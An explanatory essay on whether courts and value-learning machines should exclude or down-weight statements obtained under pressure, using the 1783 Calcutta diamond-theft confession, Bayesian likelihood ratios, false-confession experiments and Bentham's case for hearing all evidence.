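# Excluding or down-weighting statements obtained under pressure

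## The choice between ignoring a pressured statement and discounting it

Pressure is any threat, promise, deception or manipulation that changes how likely a person is to say something, whether or not it is true. Someone who does not want to take a pressured statement at face value has two main options, exclusion and down-weighting. Exclusion means reaching a conclusion as if the speaker had never made the statement. Down-weighting means using the statement but giving it less weight because of how it was obtained. Courts in England and in countries that adopted English law have argued over this choice for confessions since the eighteenth century. Anyone who builds a machine to learn what people want from what they say faces the same choice.

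### The diamonds at the Calcutta post office

On June 12, 1783, Mirza Chattoor stood trial before the Supreme Court at Fort William, the English court in Calcutta, for stealing five rough diamonds and a cut one. Justice John Hyde, who heard the case with Chief Justice Sir Elijah Impey, took notes, which the New Jersey Institute of Technology has transcribed. The prosecution alleged that Chattoor had taken the diamonds from letters at the post office. The postmaster, Henry Chicheley Plowden, sent for Chattoor to question him. Chattoor at first denied taking anything, then offered to confess if Plowden would forgive him. Plowden promised to forgive him as far as he could, and Chattoor confessed and told him where to find the diamonds and the other things he had stolen.

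The prosecution's only evidence, according to the notes that NJIT has transcribed, was the confession and the discoveries that followed from it. Impey told the jury to treat both as no evidence and therefore to acquit. The jurors conferred for a few minutes and found Chattoor not guilty.

That is a strong form of exclusion, because the court set aside the physical discoveries along with the words. If the court had down-weighted the confession instead, the jury would have heard it together with the promise and considered how far the promise accounted for it. A man who expects forgiveness risks less by confessing, so even an innocent man might do it to be rid of a suspicious postmaster. The bare admission therefore deserves less trust than the same words from a man who had been offered nothing. The hiding place is harder to discount, because an innocent Chattoor could not have learned from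 the promise where the stolen diamonds were. He would have needed some other way of knowing, such as having watched the thief. A jury free to weigh all this would probably have convicted.

### Admissibility, weight and wrongdoing

Lawyers separate several questions that ordinary talk about forced confessions runs together. One is admissibility, which concerns whether the fact-finder, the judge or jury who decides what happened, may use a statement at all. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the usual view that inadmissible evidence may still be relevant. The American scholar James Bradley Thayer wrote in 1898 that reason itself rejects irrelevant evidence, whereas it takes a rule of law to reject relevant evidence. Such a rule often bars one use of a statement and permits others. For example, a court that will not accept an absent person's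 words as proof of what they assert may still hear them to show what an accused who claims duress had been told.

Weight is how much a statement proves once it is before the fact-finder. Skinnider (2005), in *The Art of Confessions*, points out that the defence can still argue that an admitted confession is too unreliable to be given any weight. *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, a law course handout, gives a similar example, in which a jury hears an alleged eyewitness and then disregards the testimony completely because it thinks the witness is lying. Giving a confession no weight leads to the same verdict as excluding it, but a jury that gives it no weight has decided that it proves nothing, while a judge can exclude it without having any opinion about whether it is true.

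Whether it was wrong to obtain a statement is a separate question from how much weight the statement deserves. Torture may extract a true account of where a body lies, and a courteous officer may get a false account from someone who has not slept. Skinnider lists the young, the intellectually disabled, the sleep-deprived and people in drug withdrawal among those at risk of making false statements.

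The Calcutta judges said almost nothing about weight. In the passage transcribed by NJIT, Impey excluded the confession because admitting it would be a "breach of faith". Chattoor had relied on the promise, and Plowden could have kept it by never telling anyone what he had heard. Hyde agreed, but considered whether the prosecution had kept the promise by charging grand larceny when it could probably have charged theft from a dwelling house, which carried the death penalty. He decided it had not, because Plowden had promised forgiveness, not a milder prosecution. In a memorandum, also transcribed by NJIT, Hyde added a thought he had not voiced in court, that Plowden ought not to have made any such promise. The acquittal, however, rested on the wrong of using the confession rather than on any wrong in making the promise.

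In the American prosecution *Commonwealth v. Dillon* (1792), the argument was only about how much weight to give a confession. The prisoner, apparently still a minor, denied his guilt for some time, complained that he lacked clothes, fire and food, and then confessed several times. University of Chicago Press' *Amendments V and VI* reprints part of the report, in which the defence cites authorities to warn the jury against confessions extorted through force, hope or fear. The report also contains the reply that "the hope of mercy actuates almost every criminal who confesses his crime", so hope alone is no reason to disbelieve him. This is a fair point about whether a confession is true, but Impey could have accepted it, been sure that Chattoor was a thief, and still directed an acquittal.

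### Putting numbers on weight

Probability can express a change in weight exactly. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a claim, given what they already know. Odds express the same belief as a ratio. If a suspect has a 20 percent probability of being guilty and an 80 percent probability of being innocent, the odds of guilt are 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before hearing a new piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after taking it into account.

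What connects them is the likelihood ratio. For a statement, this is how many times more probable the statement is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the likelihood ratio with an example from the legal scholar Richard Lempert. Blood found at a crime scene is type A, as is the blood of the accused. If the accused left it, the probability of finding type A is 1. If someone else did, and half the possible suspects have type A, the probability is 0.5. The ratio is 2 to 1, so the match doubles the odds of guilt. If only a quarter of the suspects had type A, the ratio would be 4 to 1. A ratio of 1 to 1 would leave the odds unchanged, since the evidence would be equally probable either way.

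A confession works the same way, although the figures have to be invented. Suppose the odds of guilt are 1 to 4 before a suspect speaks, and that 60 percent of guilty suspects and 2 percent of innocent ones confess when offered nothing. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the posterior odds are 30 to 4, a probability of about 88 percent. Now suppose the questioner promises forgiveness, which raises the rates to 80 percent among the guilty and 20 percent among the innocent. The likelihood ratio falls to 4, the posterior odds are 4 to 4, and the probability of guilt is 50 percent.

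A fact-finder who ignores the promise puts the probability of guilt at 88 percent, one who discounts the confession correctly puts it at 50, and one who excludes the confession leaves it at 20. Discounting here means using the confession rates of people under that pressure instead of the rates of people under none, not penalising bad behaviour. Exclusion treats the likelihood ratio as 1 to 1 even when it is really 4 to 1, so in this example it discards the information that would have raised the probability from 20 to 50 percent. Defenders of exclusion have to show either that something makes up for this loss or that real fact-finders would not have arrived at 50 percent.

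Some writers measure weight by the change in probability instead of the ratio, and that change depends on the rest of the evidence. The pressured confession above raises the probability of guilt by 30 points for a suspect at 20 percent, but by only about 7 points for a suspect already at 90 percent. A larger difficulty is that nobody has the figures for most evidence. Even where counts exist, someone must choose which group to count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long dispute about whether any choice is the right one. For Chattoor, the group might be everyone whom an employer questioned about a theft, or only those to whom the employer had promised forgiveness, and the share of innocent people who confess could differ greatly between the two. The rule is still useful without exact numbers because it identifies the comparison a listener has to make, between what a guilty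 person and an innocent person would have said in the same situation.

### From a statement back to its cause

A fact-finder who hears a suspect's statement has to work out whether guilt, a promise made to the suspect, or both produced it. Because the fact-finder cannot observe guilt directly, they infer the cause that best explains the statement.

A value learner is in the same position. This is a machine that infers what people want from their words and behaviour and then acts on the result. It tries to infer a reward function, a formal description of how good each outcome is. Suppose a machine plans an elderly woman's care, and she tells it that she is happy to move into a nursing home while her son, who would like to have her house, stands beside her. Under one candidate reward function, moving is better for her than staying, and under another it is worse. The machine needs to compare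 how probable her words are under each, given that her son is in the room. If she would have said the same thing either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and the machine has learned nothing about her wishes. If she would have objected in front of her son had she not wanted to move, the machine can still learn a good deal from her words.

Such a machine can exclude the sentence and keep the belief it had before, or it can down-weight the sentence by using a lower ratio. Down-weighting requires some model of how the son's presence affects what she says.

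The comparison with a jury is imperfect, however. Plowden could look for the diamonds where Chattoor said they were, but no one can check a wish that way. Her later behaviour offers some evidence of what she wants, but the son can put pressure on that too. A jury also judges a statement after someone else has applied the pressure. A value learner talks to the people it learns from, so it may make promises itself, as Plowden did, and then have to judge the statements that follow.

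### How the courts came to exclude

*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a review of research on false confessions by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, reports that until the eighteenth century English common law admitted confessions no matter how the questioner had obtained them. This began to change in the 1740s, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Historians of Criminal Procedure in Support of Respondent*, a submission to the United States Supreme Court by Godsey, Hitchcock and colleagues (2022). When a confession followed a promise of leniency, some judges excluded it, some let the jury hear it with a warning to be sceptical, and others ignored the promise. By the 1760s the judges had settled on excluding confessions that a threat or promise had induced.

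The historians' dates are more convincing than Skinnider's statement that the rule developed along with England's professional police, founded in 1829. Skinnider's own leading case, *Warickshall*, is from 1783, the year of Chattoor's trial. In 1784, as Godsey and colleagues note, another English court held that even "the slightest hope of mercy" made a confession inadmissible. However, the historians wrote their brief to support one side of a lawsuit, and much of their evidence for the period comes from trial reports that a publisher sold as entertainment and that often left out points of procedure.

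By 1827 the rule was strict enough that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked its foundations. In his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, published that year, he argued that courts should hear all relevant evidence unless it was superfluous or would cause too much delay, expense or vexation.

Defenders of exclusion have answered with arguments from reliability, deterrence and dignity. The first is that pressure produces untrustworthy statements, which fact-finders cannot be relied on to discount correctly. The second is that police and other questioners will have less reason to apply pressure if courts refuse to use the resulting statements. The third is that using a person's forced words against them wrongs them, even when the words are true. The House of Lords, in a 2005 opinion that Skinnider quotes, relied on all three together, citing possible unreliability, the importance of proper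 police behaviour, and the principle that nobody can be compelled to incriminate themselves. Impey's objection about breach of faith is closest to the dignity argument, since it concerned what the court itself would be doing if it admitted the confession.

Each ground for exclusion contradicts an assumption that Bentham's position needs. Those who argue from reliability deny that fact-finders can weigh a pressured statement well enough to be better off hearing it. Those who argue from deterrence deny that a court can settle the case in front of it without affecting how the next suspect is questioned. Those who argue from dignity deny that a correct verdict is the only purpose of a trial.

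## How pressure changes what a statement shows

How much a jury should discount a statement made under pressure depends on how often guilty and innocent people say the same thing under the same treatment. Researchers can measure those rates in a laboratory, and without them nobody can tell whether a jury has discounted the statement correctly.

### A network of fact, pressure and statement

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a hypothesis or an item of evidence, and arrows run from "parent" nodes to the "child" nodes whose probabilities depend on them (Mortera and Thompson, 2025, *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*). Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its parents' states.

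A diagram of a statement made under pressure needs three nodes: the fact (whether the suspect is guilty), the pressure and the statement. Arrows run from the fact and the pressure to the statement. Drawing no arrow between the fact and the pressure means assuming that questioners press the guilty and the innocent equally. On that assumption, learning that the police threatened a suspect does not change the probability of guilt until the suspect speaks, and then it changes how much the statement proves. Schum (1999), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, calls this ancillary evidence, meaning evidence about the strength of other evidence. Such evidence is common. Schum and a colleague analysed 395 items of evidence about Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed for murder in 1927, and classed 231 as ancillary.

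A simple model of pressure fills in the table for the statement. Suppose that pressure overrides a fraction q of suspects, who then confess whatever the truth is, and that everyone else speaks as they would have spoken under no pressure. Let g be the share of guilty people who confess without pressure and i the share of innocent people who do. Then:

probability of confessing if guilty = q + (1 − q)g

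probability of confessing if innocent = q + (1 − q)i

likelihood ratio = [q + (1 − q)g] / [q + (1 − q)i]

With the invented rates used earlier for suspects offered nothing (60 percent for the guilty and 2 percent for the innocent), the ratio falls as follows.

| Suspects overridden (q) | Guilty who confess | Innocent who confess | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| 10% | 64% | 11.8% | 5.4 |
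| 50% | 80% | 51% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 96% | 90.2% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Even mild pressure can remove most of a confession's value as evidence. If pressure makes one suspect in ten confess regardless of guilt, false confessions increase almost sixfold, because there were so few to begin with, while true confessions increase by only a fifteenth. The damage is therefore greatest when a confession was strong evidence because innocent people almost never confess without pressure.

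The listener often does not know whether the questioner applied pressure. The listener should then average the confession rates over the possibilities before taking the ratio. Suppose there is an even chance that the police promised forgiveness, and that the promise would raise the confession rate from 60 to 80 percent for the guilty and from 2 to 20 percent for the innocent. The average rates are 70 percent and 11 percent, so the ratio is 6.4. This is much closer to the ratio of 4 for a confession after a promise than to the ratio of 30 for a confession without one.

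### When pressure explains everything

In the bottom row of the table, the pressure screens off the fact. It explains the statement completely, so the statement tells the listener nothing more about guilt:

P(guilty | confession, pressure) = P(guilty | pressure)

A confession made under pressure is no evidence of guilt if the guilty and the innocent are equally likely to give in, even if not everyone does. If 40 percent of each group confessed, for example, the likelihood ratio would be 1. Excluding the confession would then lose no information, because a fact-finder who ignored it and one who discounted it correctly would both keep the belief they started with.

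The ratio can also fall below 1. Stewart (1996), in *The Interrogator's Fallacy*, a column in *Scientific American*, sets out a result by Robert Matthews. Let p be the probability of guilt before the confession, and let r be the probability that an innocent person confesses divided by the probability that a guilty person does. This r is the likelihood ratio turned upside down. By Bayes' rule:

P(guilty | confession) = p × P(confession | guilty) / [p × P(confession | guilty) + (1 − p) × P(confession | innocent)]

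Dividing the top and bottom by P(confession | guilty) leaves Matthews's formula:

P(guilty | confession) = p / [p + r(1 − p)]

The result is greater than p only if the denominator, p + r(1 − p), is less than 1, which requires r to be less than 1. When r equals 1, the formula returns p, which is screening off again. When r is greater than 1, innocent people confess more readily than guilty ones, so a confession lowers the probability of guilt. For example, if p is 50 percent and r is 1.5, a confession lowers the probability to 40 percent. Matthews called the assumption that this can never happen the "interrogator's fallacy".

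Stewart suggests that when police question suspected terrorists, innocent suspects might be more likely to confess than guilty ones. A real terrorist may have trained to resist interrogation, while an innocent suspect may be compliant or suggestible. Stewart finds it plausible that this led to some of the terrorism convictions that British courts later overturned, but he gives no confession rates for either group.

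De Macedo (2008) objects in *Guilt by Statistical Association* that Matthews and Stewart overlook the interrogation itself. Police are more likely to interrogate guilty people than innocent ones, so being interrogated is also evidence of guilt. In De Macedo's example, John starts with a 75 percent probability of guilt, or odds of 3 to 1. Police are nine times as likely to interrogate a guilty person as an innocent one, and 40 percent of guilty suspects confess when interrogated, compared with 60 percent of innocent ones. Multiplying 3 by 9, and then by two thirds for the ratio of the confession rates, gives odds of 18 to 1, or about 95 percent. De Macedo concludes that a confession can be evidence of guilt even if innocent people confess more readily.

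The arithmetic is right but does not support that conclusion. Before John confessed, the odds that he was guilty were already 27 to 1, and his confession cut them to 18 to 1. The interrogation raised the probability of guilt and the confession lowered it, as Matthews's formula predicts if p includes everything known before the confession. De Macedo's argument shows that the network sometimes needs an arrow from the fact to the pressure. If police reserve harsh questioning for people they have good reason to suspect, the harshness is a sign of guilt. But a jury that has already heard those reasons would count them twice if it also treated the harshness as evidence.

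### Accusing students of cheating

Criminal cases rarely show how often innocent people confess, because nobody knows for certain which suspects are innocent. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they knew who was guilty. They recruited 330 students at an American university to solve some logic problems alone and others with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. In half of the sessions, the partner asked for help with a problem that each of them was supposed to solve alone, and students who gave an answer broke the rules. In the other half, the partner did not ask for help.

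An experimenter who did not know which students had cheated then accused every student individually in a small, bare, windowless room. He said that the student and their partner had the same wrong answer, and that the professor was upset, might treat the matter as cheating, and wanted a signed admission. If a student refused, he repeated his script up to three more times.

The researchers varied two tactics. In minimization, the experimenter expressed sympathy, offered face-saving excuses and suggested that signing was in the student's interest. Under the deal, students who signed would keep the credit for taking part but would have to return for another session without credit. If they refused, the professor would handle the matter as he saw fit. The experimenter told students who were not offered the deal that the professor would get a call whether or not they signed.

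Russano and colleagues excluded 14 students who were highly suspicious of the study's purpose, two who asked to leave and 18 who did not follow the script for guilt, mainly because they refused to help. Of the remaining 296, half were guilty. The last two columns below apply Bayes' rule to the confession rates, starting from a 50 percent and a 20 percent probability of guilt, respectively.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Likelihood ratio | Guilt after confession, from 50% | Guilt after confession, from 20% |
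|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 88% | 66% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 84% | 56% |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 82% | 53% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 67% | 34% |

Each tactic alone reduced the confession's weight as evidence, and the two together reduced its likelihood ratio by about three quarters. Even the weakest confession was evidence of guilt, because Matthews's r never rose above one half among the students, well below the level at which a confession suggests innocence.

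A confession obtained without any tactic is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only 6 percent of innocent students confessed in that condition, but if 20 percent of suspects are guilty, 34 percent of those who confess are innocent. *Proposal to Reverse the View of a Confession*, an article in the *Michigan Journal of Law Reform*, warns against confusing these two figures, an error called the fallacy of the transposed conditional. Its example is George Allen, whom a court convicted in 1983 of the rape and murder of Mary Bell although only his confession connected him to the crime.

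The same article interprets William Blackstone's maxim, that it is better for ten criminals to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted, as requiring a probability of guilt of about 91 percent. It calculates that a confession can raise the probability to that level only if the other evidence already brings it to at least 51 percent. Based on the students' confession rates, the other evidence would need to establish a probability of about 57 percent if neither tactic was used and about 83 percent if both were.

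### What the likelihood ratio of a confession hides

A denial also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of guilty people who deny divided by the share of innocent people who deny. For students who faced no tactic it was 0.54/0.94, or 0.57, and for students who faced both tactics it was 0.13/0.57, or 0.23. A lower ratio favours innocence more strongly, so the tactics that weakened a confession made a denial stronger evidence of innocence. If the probability of guilt starts at 50 percent, a denial lowers it to 36 percent when no tactic was used and to 19 percent when both were.

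Confessions and denials are bound together by a rule known as conservation of expected evidence, under which the average of the beliefs one might hold after an observation equals the belief held before it. The students' rates show why. With no tactic and equal numbers of guilty and innocent people, 26 percent of all suspects confess and 74 percent deny. A confession takes the probability of guilt to 88.5 percent and a denial takes it to 36.5 percent. Weighting each figure by how often it occurs gives:

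0.26 × 88.5% + 0.74 × 36.5% = 50%

With both tactics, 65 percent of suspects confess, and the average probability of guilt across all suspects is again 50 percent. The average doesn't change because every guilty suspect either confesses or denies. If a confession raises the probability of guilt, a denial must lower it, so an interrogator who takes a confession as proof of guilt cannot also treat a denial as evidence of guilt.

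The rule holds only for a listener who uses the right rates. Suppose the questioner uses both tactics, but the listener doesn't know this and judges every answer by the rates for questioning without either tactic. The listener's average belief in guilt then rises from 50 to 70 percent, although the share of suspects who are guilty has not changed.

The value of the whole exchange depends on how far it reduces uncertainty on average, whichever answer comes back. The usual unit is the bit. Someone who thinks guilt and innocence equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, and learning the truth for certain would remove all of it. For any other probability p, the uncertainty is:

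H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When no tactic is used, a confession leaves 0.52 bits of uncertainty and a denial leaves 0.95. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.83 bits, so the exchange provides about 0.17 bits of information. The same calculation for every condition gives these results.

| Tactic | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Guilt after denial, from 50% | Bits supplied, from 50% | Bits supplied, from 20% |
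|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 36% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Deal | 0.33 | 25% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Minimization | 0.23 | 19% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.23 | 19% | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Minimization made each confession weaker evidence of guilt, but it almost doubled the information about guilt that came from knowing whether a suspect confessed. The simple model of overriding cannot explain this increase. If pressure overrides the same fraction of guilty and innocent suspects, it can only reduce the information, because it replaces some informative answers with automatic confessions.

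Minimization increased confessions more among the guilty than among the innocent. With no tactic, 54 percent of the guilty and 94 percent of the innocent did not confess. If minimization deterred no one from confessing, it persuaded about 65 percent of those guilty holdouts and only 13 percent of the innocent ones. Minimization separated the guilty from the innocent better than a bare request did. Adding the deal undid that gain, because it raised true confessions by only 6 percentage points, from 81 to 87 percent, and false confessions by 25 points.

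Minimization can yield more information and still be a bad policy for a court, because bits measure uncertainty without regard to which mistake is worse. For every 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, it produced 35 more true confessions and 12 more false ones, or about three extra true confessions for each extra false one. If a confession were enough to convict, anyone who thinks that convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting ten guilty ones would reject that trade.

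### How far the figures can be trusted

The ranking of the conditions by information depends on a few students. With 296 students in eight groups, each group had about 37 people, so the 6 percent false confession rate with no tactic represents about two students. If two more innocent students had signed, the ratio with no tactic would have been about 4.3 instead of 7.67, slightly below the ratio for minimization. Russano and colleagues found no significant evidence that the tactics changed the odds of confessing by different factors for guilty and innocent students, and they report no test of the ratios.

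The students also faced an angry professor rather than prison. Russano and colleagues expect that fewer real suspects would confess, since the consequences are worse, but that the same psychological processes apply. The effect may go in the same direction in a police station, but there is no reason to expect a ratio of exactly 2.02.

A court cannot find out how much pressure mattered by asking the person who was under it. Innocent students rated the pressure, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 5.24 with minimization and 3.45 without. Guilty students' ratings did not differ significantly, although minimization had changed their behaviour more than it changed the innocent students' behaviour.

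*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), a Campbell Collaboration review, combined the results of 29 laboratory experiments, including this one. The review compared three styles of questioning. Accusatorial questioning presumes guilt and seeks a confession through minimization, intimidation or false claims about the evidence. Information-gathering questioning builds rapport, asks for a full account and then tests it against the evidence. Direct questioning, the baseline, only asks whether the person did it.

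The review reports odds ratios, which show how many times greater the odds of confessing are under one style than under another. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Style, compared with direct questioning | True confessions | False confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Accusatorial | 1.33 (0.85 to 2.10) | 3.03 (1.83 to 5.02) |
| Information-gathering | 2.43 (1.29 to 4.59) | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) |

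Accusatorial questioning roughly tripled the odds of a false confession without clearly increasing true ones. Information-gathering increased true confessions without clearly changing false ones.

These averages cast doubt on the idea that pressure usually makes answers more informative. The accusatorial figures, applied to the students' rates of 46 and 6 percent, imply that about 53 percent of the guilty and 16 percent of the innocent would confess. The likelihood ratio would fall to 3.3, and the exchange would supply 0.11 bits instead of 0.17. The information-gathering figures imply rates of 67 and 4 percent, a ratio of about 16, and 0.36 bits. On this rough calculation, a questioner learns more by building rapport than by using any of the tactics that Russano and colleagues tried.

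The calculation is rough partly because the estimates for true and false confessions come from overlapping but different sets of experiments. For the accusatorial comparison, there were 12 experiments on true confessions and 20 on false ones. Catlin and colleagues also found signs that experiments were more likely to be published if accusatorial questioning produced false confessions, so 3.03 may be too high. The evidence on minimization alone is unsettled. The odds ratio for true confessions was 2.43 in experiments that tested minimization against direct questioning, but 0.82 when estimated from indirect comparisons.

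Confession rates also varied a great deal between experiments. In one, researchers falsely accused people of crashing a computer by touching a forbidden key, and between 35 and 100 percent signed a confession, depending on how fast they had been typing and whether someone claimed to have seen them do it. Other researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, and none confessed, even when a false witness came forward. People can more easily doubt whether they brushed a key than whether they broke a lamp. In an experiment where police officers did the questioning, none of the 120 innocent men confessed. But those men counted as innocent because they had refused to cheat, and such people may also be harder to push into a false admission. Russano and colleagues likewise made their guilty group more compliant than their innocent one by excluding students who would not help their partner, though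 they say that putting those students back did not change the pattern.

### Details that only the culprit could know

A confession usually contains details as well as an admission. A detail that an innocent person could not have supplied because of pressure alone, such as the hiding place of Chattoor's diamonds, can restore much of the weight a confession loses when it is obtained under pressure.

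If nine in ten culprits but only one in a hundred innocent suspects would name the right hiding place while confessing, that detail has a likelihood ratio of 90. A confession without the detail, obtained using both of Russano's tactics, has a ratio of 2.02 and raises the probability of guilt from 20 percent to 34 percent. Adding the detail multiplies that ratio by 90 and raises the probability to about 98 percent. If the police have already told the suspect about the hiding place, and an innocent person would repeat it as readily as a guilty one, the detail's ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 34 percent.

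Lawyers often define such details as knowledge that only the culprit could have. Jellema (2024) studied 438 Dutch rulings that mention the idea, and argues in *Perpetrator knowledge* that this definition is all or nothing when such knowledge should be a matter of degree. In one murder case, someone had used the victim's bank card after the killing, and the suspect mentioned on a tapped phone that the sum was 350 euros. The newspapers had not printed the figure, but the police had told the victim's family and rumours had spread through the village, so an innocent man could have heard it. The suspect then hastily began to mention other sums, as if to cover a slip. The court thought an innocent man would not have done that, and convicted him partly for this reason.

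Jellema uses a Bayesian network to show how quickly a possible leak weakens a detail as evidence. A suspect whose initial probability of guilt is 1 percent names the type of gun used in a murder. If the interrogators certainly did not reveal it, the probability of guilt rises to about 82 percent. With a 1 percent chance that they revealed it, the probability is 48 percent; with a 10 percent chance, it is 10 percent; and if they certainly revealed it, it is 1.2 percent. Jellema invented the inputs, but the steep fall has the same cause as in the simple model of pressure: almost no innocent suspect would otherwise know the detail, so even an unlikely leak becomes the main way an innocent suspect could learn it. Jellema also warns against giving a detail no weight just because a leak is possible. Even with a 50 percent chance of a leak, naming the gun more than doubles the probability of guilt.

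Leaked details are common in the false confessions that have come to light. *Substance of False Confessions* (Garrett, 2010) examined the confessions of 38 people whom DNA later cleared, and found that 36 included accurate details that the public did not know. In 27 of the cases, police had testified that they had not disclosed the details. A follow-up, *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, added 26 more false confessions, 24 of which contained details that matched the crime scene. These cases show that an accurate detail is weak evidence without a record of who mentioned it first. They cannot establish how often false confessions in general contain such details, because police and prosecutors are more likely to drop a confession that gets the facts wrong.

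The police may not have been lying when they denied leaking anything. In *Facts Only the Perpetrator Could Have Known?*, Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) had some students steal 100 dollars from a briefcase while others did unrelated tasks, and then had fellow students question both groups by telephone. The questioners gave away details of the theft to both guilty and innocent suspects. When the researchers later told every suspect to confess, the innocent ones included accurate details in their accounts. Alceste and colleagues also quote James Trainum, a Washington detective who watched the recording of a confession he had taken years earlier and realised that he had unintentionally fed the suspect her details.

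If an interrogation wasn't recorded, mistakes in the confession can show that the suspect got details from the police. Ina Post, a Dutch woman, was wrongly convicted of killing an elderly woman. Her confession changed as the police learned more, and it repeated errors that they believed at the time. According to Jellema, she claimed to remember that an item bought years earlier had cost 34 euros, but not what the item was. The police had a receipt that showed only the price.

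The order of discovery matters for the same reason. Mortera and Thompson describe a defendant who says the real killer was "a huge Samoan guy", in a case where a DNA report on blood from the scene points to someone of Samoan descent. The report supports his story strongly if he told it before he knew of the report, and much less if he could have shaped the story to fit. Stewart points out that a body found where a suspect said it would be makes guilt more probable, but a body the police had already found cannot corroborate a later confession in that way. In the Calcutta case, the postmaster did not know where the diamonds were, so he could not have told Chattoor.

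## Bentham's case for hearing everything

Bentham held that courts should hear doubtful statements and weigh them carefully, whatever made them doubtful. One of his targets was an older approach to evidence, in which the law fixed in advance how much each kind of proof was worth.

### Legal proof and torture

From the late Middle Ages until the eighteenth century, criminal courts in much of continental Europe followed a system called legal proof. Lee (2025), in *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding*, describes its ranking of evidence, drawing on the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška. Two unimpeachable eyewitnesses proved guilt conclusively, and so did a confession, even one obtained by torture. A single eyewitness counted for less, and circumstantial evidence counted for least.

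This ranking gave courts a reason to torture. To convict someone of a serious crime, a judge generally needed two eyewitnesses or a confession, and no amount of circumstantial evidence could take their place. A judge who strongly suspected someone but lacked two eyewitnesses needed a confession, and the law allowed torture to obtain one. Lawyers knew that people in pain say false things, so the suspect had to repeat the confession later without torture. But the court could torture a suspect who took it back, which made the repetition a poor check.

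Legal proof in effect gave a confession an infinite likelihood ratio, while exclusion gives it a ratio of 1. Both set the ratio before anyone has looked at the case. Under the opposite principle, free evaluation of evidence (also called free proof), the fact-finder hears all relevant evidence and decides its weight without fixed rules.

England left verdicts to juries and never adopted the continental system, but English lawyers also ranked evidence. Twining (2019), in *Bentham's Theory of Evidence*, identifies Bentham's main target as *The Law of Evidence*, a 1754 treatise by the judge Sir Jeffrey Gilbert. Gilbert organized his treatise around a ranking of evidence by weight, with written evidence above spoken evidence. Bentham thought it was a mistake to have any formal rules for judging probability, whether they ranked evidence or excluded it.

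### Why Bentham thought exclusion does harm

Bentham argued his case at length in the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* and more briefly in the *Introductory View*, which he wrote for both lawyers and non-lawyers. The wording of the *Rationale* is partly John Stuart Mill's. Bentham started the work three times between 1802 and 1812, and the young Mill merged the three drafts and simplified the longest sentences (introduction to Mill's *Miscellaneous Writings*, 1989). The manuscripts Mill used have since disappeared, according to Lewis (1990) in *The Background to Bentham on Evidence*, so nobody can check his version against them.

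For Bentham, the direct end of legal procedure is "rectitude of decision", which Twining explains as the correct application of good law to true facts. Courts use evidence to find those facts. A judge who refuses to hear relevant evidence therefore decides with less information, and the excluded evidence might have convicted a guilty person or saved an innocent one. Lee reports that Bentham equated excluding probative evidence with excluding justice.

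Defenders of exclusion reply that some evidence is likely to mislead. Bentham answers, in a heading of the *Introductory View* in *The Works, Volume VI*, that exclusion is "a False Security against Deception". The safeguards he considers genuine include punishment for lying, shame, questioning, evidence from the other side, written records and publicity, which discourage false testimony or help to expose it. Exclusion removes true testimony along with false, and the court does not learn which it has lost.

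Bentham also rejected exclusion based on a witness's weak mind, bad character or interest in the outcome. His point about interest mattered greatly in practice, because English courts of his time did not let people with a financial stake in a case testify. He held that any motive can lead a person either to tell the truth or to lie. A promise of leniency can do both. In the cheating experiment by Russano and colleagues, the offer of a deal added some false confessions but more true ones.

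General rules work badly for such mixtures. In Twining's summary of Bentham's view, binding rules of evidence always cover too much or too little. A rule against confessions that follow a promise would exclude Chattoor's account of where he had hidden the diamonds, which was probably true. The same rule would admit a false confession from an exhausted suspect who had received no promise.

### Instructions instead of rules

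Bentham expected people to fear what juries and judges would do with suspicious evidence once the exclusions were gone. The *Introductory View* offers three safeguards in a chapter on suspicious evidence. The party who presents the evidence should declare that they believe it. The legislature should give judges a code of instructions on weighing evidence. Courts should record every case in which they have received suspicious evidence, so that others could see whether admitting it was doing harm.

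An appendix contains the instructions, which cover, for example, a witness's financial interest or situation, and second-hand evidence. A judge must consider these cautions but may decide that they do not apply. Twining describes the distinction as one between rules addressed to the will and instructions addressed to the understanding. For a confession made after a promise, a judge following such an instruction might have to consider how readily an innocent person would have accepted the same offer, and so estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

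Bentham also wanted a way to express how strongly someone believes a claim. In the *Rationale*, he complained that ordinary language cannot do this, and considered a numerical scale. He concluded that only an infinite scale would be true, but that nobody could apply it in court. Odds are such a scale, since they can rise without limit.

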